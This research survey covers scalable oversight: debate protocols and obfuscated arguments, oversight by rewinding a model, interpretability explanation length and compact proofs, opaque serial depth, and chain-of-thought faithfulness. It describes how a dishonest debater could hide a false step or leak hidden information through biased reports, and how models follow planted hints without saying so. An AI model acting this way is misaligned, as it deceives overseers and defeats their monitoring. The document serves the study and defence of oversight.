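Checking becomes difficult when the version that people can judge is much longer than the model's own computation. Suppose a model reaches its answer in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and explaining each one takes 1,000 steps that they can. The full explanation has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a shortcut in which Alice writes down only her own 1,000 steps, Bob picks the false one, and Alice explains that one in full. This takes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but only if Bob knows which step is false. Otherwise, he has to check all the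 explanations, which total a million steps.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, without an opponent who can find flaws, people should trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw it had. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions lacked such an argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

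Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Here is how Alice's 100-step argument for a wrong answer would go:

1. Alice states her answer. Bob gives it a probability of 0, because he knows it is wrong.
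2. Alice says that this is too low, and splits the argument into ten parts of ten steps.
3. Bob says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each part therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and his estimates still imply that the whole argument fails.
4. Alice picks a part and splits it into its ten steps. Bob says there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten are true and a 10 per cent chance that one is false, which makes each step 99 per cent likely.
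5. Alice picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low. The judge checks the step.

If the step is true, Alice gains 0.01, the amount by which Bob was wrong. If it is false, she loses 0.99. She can't tell the steps apart, so her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. She can also score in the earlier rounds by correctly saying which way Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous ones, but here they don't conflict. So a dishonest Alice gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can find.

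The theorem has two parts. In both, d is the number of rounds of splitting, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors.

- *An honest Alice can win.* If she can answer every sub-claim and her argument isn't too sensitive, her average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- *A dishonest Alice does worse.* Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score to at most s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that he can shrink by computing more.

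With ρ = 4 and two rounds, an honest Alice scores at least 1/64, or about 0.016. If she answers only 80 per cent of questions correctly, she scores at most 0.0125 plus η, so training would favour honesty if η were below about 0.003. This holds on average over many questions, and Bob may still lose on some of them. His computation grows quickly with q, the number of sub-claims in each split, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims. Alice would therefore have to split her argument into fewer parts at a time.

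The theorem in the original preprint was wrong because of how it defined sensitivity. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Which true arguments fail the condition

An honest Alice with 100 true steps would have trouble in the same debate. Bob could give the same estimates, and she would gain only 0.01 whichever step she chose, which is hard to tell apart from the dishonest Alice's average of 0.

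The theorem therefore requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob denied this conclusion, he would have to be wrong about some paper by at least 26 percentage points, and Alice could profit from that.

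| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 99 papers agree | 31 | 2.6 |
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 of 99 papers agree | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 |
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1 | 100 |

The main true arguments that do badly are mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin a proof. Arguments that depend on a narrow majority also do badly. In both cases, Alice may know the right answer and still be unable to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe kind of failure, since people lose a true answer but don't accept a false one. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

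*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure for the same arguments. Alice says which sub-claims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and they continue with that one. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers agree and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so each pick has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. Sixteen picks would miss them all only about 1 per cent of the time. With three levels of such splits, 293 runs of the procedure are enough for a 99 per cent chance of catching her, whereas following every branch would require answering about 970,000 questions.

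This procedure works for each question, not just on average, and Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can do much better if its only access to human judgement is one verdict at a time. Finding a flaw takes about ρ^d such verdicts. For 100 necessary steps, that is about as much work as reading them all. So the new procedures make stable arguments much less work to check, but they can't do the same for a long chain in which every step matters.

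### Resetting a single model

All these procedures need an honest debater on one side, and people may not have an AI system they can trust to play that part. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single untrusted model and relies on the operator's ability to return the model to a saved state.

1. The model runs the computation, predicts what a person would say wherever the computation calls for human judgement, and prepares an encoded record of all this. It doesn't send the record.
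2. The operator saves the model's state.
3. The verifier asks what stands at one place in the record. The operator then resets the model, and the verifier asks about another place.
4. The verifier tests whether the answers fit together, and compares a few of the predicted judgements with real ones.

The model can't adapt its answers to earlier questions, because it has no memory of them after each reset. This removes the danger that Babai and colleagues saw in a record that changes while someone checks it. The method also requires the result to stay the same even if a small share of the judgements change. If a false result required more than 10 per cent of the predictions to be wrong, 44 random comparisons would find a wrong one 99 per cent of the time.

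In a test with up to 67 million judgements, the verifier needed a median of about 76. A small program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for the human judge. Checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as running it directly, excluding a one-time preparation. In a separate test on a standard computing task, resetting the model made proving about twice as fast as in a leading cryptographic system.

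The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the operator doesn't reset. The model must also carry out the whole computation in the form that people can judge, so the method doesn't help when that form is too long to produce.

### True statements chosen for another purpose

A debate can mislead people even when its verdict is right. Suppose Alice has to show that a drug works, and it does. She can choose accurate studies that also make a competitor's drug look dangerous, and Bob has no false statement to attack.

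*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. Alice reports a probability at every step of a computation. She can only estimate the true value by sampling, so the judge allows small errors. Alice also wants to convey the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question unrelated to the debate. She reports slightly too high a probability at each step if the answer is yes, and slightly too low if it is no.

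One report reveals almost nothing, but the information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A coin that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time looks just like one that lands heads 49.9 per cent of the time, but someone who counted the heads in a million tosses could tell which coin it was about 98 per cent of the time. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small errors that repeatedly go in the same direction over many rounds. This would limit the bias but not remove it, and would give the judge more work.

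The model measures how much information the record contains, not whether it would change anyone's mind. Still, it shows that a rule against false statements doesn't control what else a debater communicates.

### Experiments with human judges

The theorems assume that human judgement is reliable, so it matters how well real people judge debates. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue. Judges did significantly better after hearing two opposing debaters than after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

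In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
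|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then took a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised judges' scores from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but about half of that rise could have come from doubt alone, because judges who gave up their old beliefs and guessed would have scored 50 per cent. With roughly a hundred people per experiment, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing. The weighted vote is more encouraging. AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be chance.

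People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that participants trusted an AI system's answers more after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The study also tested two simple checking procedures, and neither gave an overall advantage.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that in experiments with AI judges on code and logic, most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. It recommends finding out whether the judge uses a criticism to check the answer or just trusts the critic. When an argument is obfuscated, the judge can only trust the critic, because the critic can't point to a particular step that is wrong.

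### How to find out whether such arguments are common

The experiment by Carro and colleagues shows little about this problem because its debates had three short turns, which leave little room for a hundred-step argument. Barnes said in a comment on the 2020 post that the team had not systematically shown its obfuscated arguments to other experts.

Researchers could do this with physics and mathematics questions. Some experts would write sound arguments for right answers, and others would use the method described above to defend wrong ones. Each argument would have 10, 30 or 100 steps. Another expert who knew the right answer would have time to examine ten steps closely and would have to name a false one, if there was one. Judges from outside the field would then decide whether the objection was good. A panel would later check every step to establish where the errors were.

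If each flawed argument had one false step, a random search would find it in all of the 10-step arguments, a third of the 30-step arguments and a tenth of the 100-step arguments. If experts did much better than that on the long arguments, it would show that debaters can often find such errors. To learn how often the problem arises in practice, researchers would have to repeat the test on arguments from AI systems that were trained to win debates but not taught the method. They could then count the false arguments in which an opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but found the error no more often than a random search would.

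## Whether trained networks have explanations short enough to read

People would depend less on debaters if they could read a full account of what a model does. In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how long such an account might be. He guessed that human concepts could make an explanation at most 1,000 times shorter than the model, measured in bits. For a trillion-parameter model, that meant at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Reading that many words would take 3.3 years at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year.

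The estimate depends on how many bits of information each parameter holds:

words = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (compression × bits per word)

Greenblatt assumed 10 bits per word, so his 100-million-word explanation holds 10^9 bits. A model 1,000 times longer has 10^12 bits, or one bit for each of its trillion parameters. But developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. An explanation a thousandth as long as that larger model would have 1.6 billion words and take 53 years to read, slightly more than a career. The right length may lie between 100 million and 1.6 billion words, because engineers can often round parameters to 4 bits with little loss of performance.

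| Explanation shorter than the model by a factor of | 1 bit per parameter | 4 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 years | 133 years | 533 years |
| 1,000 | 3.3 years | 13 years | 53 years |
| 10,000 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |

Whether a person could read the explanation within a lifetime therefore depends on how far a network can be compressed, and the factor of 1,000 was a guess. The reading speed is also generous. At 20 pages a day, the pace assumed earlier for mathematical proofs, even the 200,000 pages would take 40 years.

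Greenblatt also set a high standard for the explanation. Somebody who used it to build a new AI system should get one that works as well as the original would have with 90 per cent of its training computation. He thought researchers were very far from this in 2023. When researchers replaced parts of a model with their explanations of those parts, the result usually performed worse than a much smaller model, even though they had chosen which parts to explain.

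### The case against a short account

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while people want an explanation they can hold in short-term memory. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce a model's behaviour to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

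That last step leaves out what the reader already knows. An explanation of the Dallas circuit can mention "Texas" without listing facts about Texas, whereas the model has to store those facts somewhere. So an explanation can be much shorter than any model that does the same job. This only helps where the model uses concepts that people have. But a paragraph is a very strict limit, since people regularly read whole books.

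Their argument about unusual cases is stronger. An explanation of a model's main patterns will leave out many cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often arise in those cases. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

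Covering unusual inputs can make the explanation of even a small classifier longer. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a classifier of handwritten digits, with each image divided into 16 blocks that each take one of four values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to determine every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 are necessary across all 4.3 billion possible images. The top-left block is not among the 11, yet changing it alone can change a prediction. An explanation that ignored this block would match the classifier on every test image but be wrong on some others. Many of the 4.3 billion images would look nothing like digits, however, so a person who cared only about real handwriting might accept the shorter explanation.

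### Explaining less, or looking things up

One reply is that people could explain a single behaviour at a time. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion from 2023, one participant says that explaining an important part of what a model does, or the gist of it, may be enough. Somebody would first have to find the part that mattered, but if it took up a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, Greenblatt's ratio would give an explanation of 100 to 1,600 words.

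Another participant argues for a much higher standard. An explanation that accounted for less than about 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline that uses only simple word statistics, would describe a system no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that accounted for 90 per cent might therefore leave out everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous than earlier models. The reply in the discussion is that the safety-relevant differences probably come from a few crucial places, which would help only if researchers could tell where those places are.

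The explanations cited in the discussion account for well under 98 per cent of an attention head's effect. Participants considered one head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words it has already seen. A broad description of what it does accounted for 77 per cent of its effect, and a more specific one for 30 to 40 per cent. For another common kind of head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text, they estimated that the explanation accounted for 10 to 20 per cent.

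The other reply is that nobody has to read the whole explanation. People could store it and look up what they need, as in an encyclopaedia, and Greenblatt himself included this in his idea of success. If a question concerned one page in a thousand, the reader would need 200 pages. This works less well for a question such as "Does the model ever deceive its users?", whose answer could depend on any page. An AI system could search all of them, but the reader would have to trust the search or find a way to check it.

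*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues more generally that researchers shouldn't be discouraged from trying to understand networks, because networks should be a good deal easier to understand than biological systems, and biologists aren't discouraged. Researchers can inspect and change every value in a network, which biologists cannot do with a brain. But biologists have written more about cells than any one of them has read, so their success doesn't show that the explanation of a network would be short.

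### Processes with no shortcut

A more radical doubt comes from *computational irreducibility*, an idea that Stephen Wolfram developed in the 1980s and in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. A process is irreducible if nobody can find out its result much faster than by running it step by step. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell in the next row is 1 if exactly one of these statements is true:

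- The cell above and to the left is 1.
- The cell directly above is 1, or the one to its right is, or both are.

The first rows, starting from a single 1, are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. Their middle cells are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the sequence continues with no known pattern. Computing the middle cell of the millionth row directly takes about half a trillion cell updates, and nobody knows a fundamentally quicker way.

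If a model's behaviour were irreducible, no explanation would let a person predict every answer with much less work than running the model. This could matter most when a model writes thousands of tokens, since each one depends on those before it. Park argued in a forum comment that irreducibility makes every method other than testing even less practical for AI agents, though he thought testing was probably impractical in many cases too.

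Irreducibility wouldn't rule out a short description. Rule 30 takes two sentences to state, though it can run for any number of steps. A language model is nearly the opposite, because its parameters would fill millions of pages but each token passes through perhaps a hundred layers. Irreducibility also wouldn't prevent rough predictions. About half of the cells in Rule 30's middle column are 1, as far as anyone has computed. A safety researcher may need only a rough prediction like this, such as that a model almost never gives instructions for making a weapon.

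Nobody has shown that trained networks are irreducible. Engineers can often train a small network to imitate a larger one with only a modest loss in performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep much of their behaviour after losing entire layers. At least some of the computation must therefore be unnecessary for predicting what the model does.

### Measuring explanations by the proofs they allow

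In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues present a way to measure how much an explanation shortens the work of checking a network. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and, based on the dimensions in the paper, about 8,300 parameters. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

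Gross and colleagues give a short explanation of the networks. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues used parts of this explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and they measured the length of a proof by the number of operations needed to compute that bound.

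1. *Try everything.* The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and needs no explanation.
2. *Use the structure.* A shorter proof covers only inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right about certain inputs of this kind, it must also be right about inputs that mix their numbers. The proof also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.
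3. *Use the whole explanation.* Since numbers well below the largest get little attention, the shortest proofs treat them as a group and assume the worst about it.

The last column of the table uses the pace assumed earlier, of 720,000 hand calculations a year.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try everything | 2^47 | 99.92% | 3.9 million careers |
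| Use the structure | 2^25 | 95.3% | 47 years |
| Use the whole explanation, best version | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2.9 years |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of attention | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2.9 years |

A modest amount of understanding cut the time a person would need to check the proof from millions of careers to just under one, and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more. The best short proof guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy for networks that are almost always right, and checking it still takes about 250 operations for every parameter. A person can read the explanation in ten seconds, but she would need years to confirm that a network follows it even this closely.

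More faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and they gave higher guarantees for networks where this was more nearly true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a general test of explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof whose guarantee is close to the network's actual performance.

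### Noise with no pattern

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was that the explanation left out many small values in Gross and colleagues' networks that seemed to have no purpose. These values hardly affected the answers, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the most harmful way possible, unless it shows why they don't.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1. If their signs are unrelated, the total will usually be within a few hundred of zero, but in the worst case it is 10,000. A proof that doesn't examine the effects must allow for 10,000, which may be enough to change the answer. Examining them all would make the proof long again.

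This happened when Gross and colleagues simplified attention, which is described by a table that is the product of four smaller tables. Simplifying the product itself caused only a small error. Simplifying the four tables separately took less work, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. Larger networks have many more layers through which errors could grow, so there is good reason to doubt that compact proofs will work for language models. Gross and colleagues also used toy networks, and they say the proofs gave no fundamentally new insight into them.

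### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Even if a network has a short explanation, finding it may take too long. A network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 possible sets of neurons that could form a circuit, so researchers can't try them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, 2025) asked whether any method could avoid this search. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple networks where each layer feeds the next. Language models also contain multi-layer perceptrons.

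It is NP-hard to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers, and many problems of this kind stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

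Looser requirements make the search much easier. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) explain how the requirements differ using a toy network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Part 1 passes on the second input. Parts 2 and 3 pass on the first. Parts 4 and 5 each output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1, so its output always equals the second input.

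| Parts kept | What is true of the circuit |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing at least one particular part breaks it |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any single part breaks it |
| 2, 4 | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| 1 | No smaller circuit works |

A search that removes one part at a time could stop at the circuit in the second row, which is three times larger than necessary. The circuit in the third row is smaller but suggests a different explanation, that the network combines two signals to recover an input it could have copied. For a network with a million parts, researchers can find a circuit of the first kind with about 20 tests, by repeatedly halving the range in which the circuit stops working. Finding one of the second kind can take around 10^12 tests.

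These results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct, and training may produce easier ones. They also don't show whether a short circuit exists, only how hard it can be to find. Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case because researchers know little about which networks are easy, and they add that experiments suggest real problems are at least as hard. In experiments, existing methods often find circuits that don't match the model, but the methods could also be at fault.

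Known structure can make a hard problem manageable. Simas proves that checking whether one input is unnecessary is also very hard in general, but the digit classifier was easy to check on all 4.3 billion images because it is a decision tree, and each of its end points covers a group of images. Hadad and colleagues used software for verifying neural networks to find circuits in standard image classifiers. They could guarantee that a circuit stayed close to the full network across a continuous range of inputs, while tiny changes to an input could break circuits found by testing samples. Nobody has such guarantees for a large language model, but the hardness results don't rule them out.

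### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded and that funded the work on compact proofs, develops *heuristic arguments*, which don't have to be certain or readable by people. A program uses such an argument to estimate something about a network, such as how often the network will fail. The argument may be as long as the network itself.

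Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They start by treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, a die lands on an even number half the time and above 3 half the time. If these were unrelated, they would happen together a quarter of the time. Pointing out that two of the three numbers above 3 are even corrects the estimate to a third.

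Heuristic arguments deal directly with noise. For the 10,000 small effects, we would estimate a total near zero, with a typical size of about 100, and revise the estimate if somebody found a pattern. A proof can't rely on such an estimate, because it has to hold even if there is a pattern nobody has noticed. But a heuristic estimate gives no guarantee, since a later argument can overturn it. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest moving from worst-case proofs to estimates of this kind.

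In 2025 the center adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average behaviour at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computing. Random testing is hard to beat for common behaviour, but it tends to miss rare failures, just as random checks miss a single false step. An estimate based on the network's structure might catch them. By 2026 the center's researchers had methods that beat random testing on wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training creates relationships between the weights that an estimate has to account for.

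The center's researchers have not yet managed to explain even some very small trained networks. In January 2026 the center released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, as a challenge to other researchers. The center's researchers thought they more or less fully understood a network with 32 parameters, but they had failed to understand one with 432. The larger network reads ten numbers and gives the position of the second largest, and it is right about 95 per cent of the time.

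At 16 bits per parameter, those 432 parameters take up 864 bytes, which is less than the kilobyte that Hendrycks and Hiscott thought too small for an explanation of a large model. The network is hard to understand even though a person could read all of it in a few minutes. The estimates of reading time therefore leave out the work of finding an explanation, which may be much greater than the work of reading one.

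### Measuring how explanations grow

Researchers could test Greenblatt's guess by explaining networks with between a thousand and a billion parameters. They would choose parts of each network at random, to avoid favoring easy ones, and write explanations of different lengths. They would then replace each part with what its explanation predicts and measure how much performance falls. To apply Greenblatt's standard, they would convert that drop into an equivalent amount of training computation. Other people would read the explanations and predict what the network does on new inputs, including unusual ones. The researchers would compare these predictions with those of people who hadn't read the explanations.

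The important result would be how the necessary length of an explanation grows with the number of parameters in the network. Suppose a million-parameter network needs 1,600 words, as Greenblatt's ratio implies at 16 bits per parameter. If the length grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need 1.6 billion words, which would take 53 years to read. If it grows with the square root, the model would need 1.6 million words, which a person could read in under three weeks.

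Finding a short explanation that passed these tests would show that one exists for that network, but finding only long ones would be weaker evidence that no short one exists, because the hardness results give a reason why researchers could have missed it. Failure would be more informative for networks that people built to follow a known short program, because researchers could then see how often their methods miss an explanation that exists.

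## Whether written reasoning shows the computation behind an answer

The tiny AlgZoo networks give only an answer, so researchers have to look for the reasoning in the parameters. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*, which seems to break the computation into steps. Anyone can check a line such as "347 × 6 = 2,082", and developers can score each line during training. But a correct line may have nothing to do with how the model got its answer, just as a pupil who copies an answer can write correct working underneath it.

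### Why a long computation has to go through the text

A model produces each token by passing information through its layers in order, from first to last. When it computes the next token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but only the written token returns to the first layer. So a chain of dependent steps too long for one pass through the layers has to continue through the text the model writes.

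Suppose a model with 100 layers has to find the 1,000th row of Rule 30, and each layer can work out one row from the row before. Nobody knows a real shortcut, so the model would have to write out its latest row nine times before reaching the answer.

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations it can carry out between one readable result and the next, where each operation needs the result of the one before. Each operation takes at most two numbers, but pairs can be added at the same time, so adding 1,024 numbers takes a chain of ten operations.

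In the seven-parameter network from earlier, for example, the longest chain runs through the second unit and has six operations: multiplying an input by 1.3, adding the other product, subtracting 1.3, replacing a negative result with 0, multiplying by 1.54, and subtracting that from the first unit's share. But the rules treat any ordinary function of one number as a single operation, so the first multiplication can be merged with the subtraction of 1.3, and the replacement with 0 can be merged with the multiplication by 1.54, which leaves four operations.

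The depth is the smallest number that any circuit of reasonable size can achieve. Without a limit on size, a giant table of every possible input and its output would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each can handle.

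| Model | Layers | Depth is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The bound for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 × log₂(length of text), so doubling the text adds eight operations to the bound. This model does about two billion operations per token, but nearly all of them can be done in parallel. Enough people, each taking ten seconds per operation, could finish a token in about 12.5 hours.

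In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, lowered the bound for this model to 1,954 by using a more generous definition of an operation. Among open models that reason in text, it found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is only about twice as deep.

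Models that send each token through only some of their parameters may be shallower still. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model, with 11 billion active parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is rough, because the first model had 28 layers and its figure was for a text of only 512 tokens.

### Designs with hidden intermediate results

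Other designs let a model carry results forward without writing them down. The table shows roughly how each design would change the bound of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma model.

| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model that writes every token | 4,490 |
| Looped model that runs all its layers four times per token | 18,000 |
| Model that replaces 1,000 written tokens with hidden states | 4.5 million |
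| Model that keeps a hidden memory between conversations | No fixed limit |

In the last design, each stored item can build on earlier ones, so the chain can grow for as long as people use the model. A recurrent network is in between, because it passes a hidden state from each token to the next and its depth therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Depth is an imperfect measure of hidden reasoning because it also counts trivial operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeats a small calculation that keeps its numbers in range. This adds 12,200 to its depth, although each calculation involves only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in the measure.

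### Which results count as readable

All these figures depend on which results people count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody has a precise definition of "readable", but they propose two properties as evidence that a result is.

In one sense, written reasoning shows the computation behind an answer if people can use the reasoning to answer questions about that computation. Researchers can test this by adding something to some prompts and asking a reader to tell from the reasoning alone which prompts contained it.

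The other is that people can understand the information in the result. We should expect this if training mostly rewarded the model for imitating human writing or pleasing human readers. Training on hard problems weakens the expectation, because it rewards any text that leads to the right answer, readable or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this effect is still small but could grow with much more training of this kind. Researchers can check by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on something other than the meaning, although unfamiliar wording can also lower performance.

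A model's intermediate results may be readable without explaining much about how it reached its answer. For example, a text diffusion model, which revises a whole text at once, might write "The answer is 8" and then change it to "The answer is 7". The two drafts don't show why the model changed its answer.

Redwood Research counts text as readable if the model first learned its tokens from material people can understand, even if later training makes the reasoning garbled. Companies can apply this rule before they train a model, which makes depth easier to report, but a model can then have a low depth even when nobody can follow its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the text itself for *legibility* (whether a person can follow it) and *coverage* (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed).

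### What happens when researchers plant a hint

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful to the reasoning behind an answer by planting a hint, a method that *CRoS* (2026) describes clearly. They take questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to that answer. They then count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint. If the model switches on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on ten of them, it scores 25 per cent.

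In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed fewer than 20 per cent of the hints they used, according to *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026). Such scores depend on how acknowledgements are judged. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method classified 69.7 per cent of the reasoning as faithful and another classified 82.6 per cent as faithful. The test may also be too harsh, since *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The test has also become less useful because recent models often ignore hints altogether, as *Value Leakage* (2026) points out.

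Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models can leave a hint out of their written reasoning only when they don't need that reasoning to use the hint, but they had tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), using 60 difficult science questions for each model. Simple hints gave the wrong answer directly, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it.

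All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. They also followed them without saying so more often than chance, by margins ranging from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this margin fell to nearly zero for most models. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, which had received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always said so.

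These results support Emmons and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't show why a model ignores a complex hint. The model may be unable to work out the hint, or having to reason about the hint may make the model less inclined to use it.

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much the models needed written reasoning by subtracting their accuracy without it from their accuracy with it. For multiplying long numbers, the difference was between 44 and 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Opus 4.8. Even when the models could have worked out a hint without writing anything, they usually wrote about it. This helps people who read the text today, but the models don't have to write about such hints, so further training could change how often they do.

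### Influences that necessary reasoning leaves out

Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' records. They used cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of diagnosing correctly if it had to answer immediately. They then ran the model at least 1,000 times with and without one fact, such as the patient's sex.

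If the model is right in 50 per cent of runs with the fact and 40 per cent without it, the fact mattered in at least a fifth of the right answers, since

(50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2

On average, the patient's sex affected at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and a note about the hormone thyroxine affected at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either effect.

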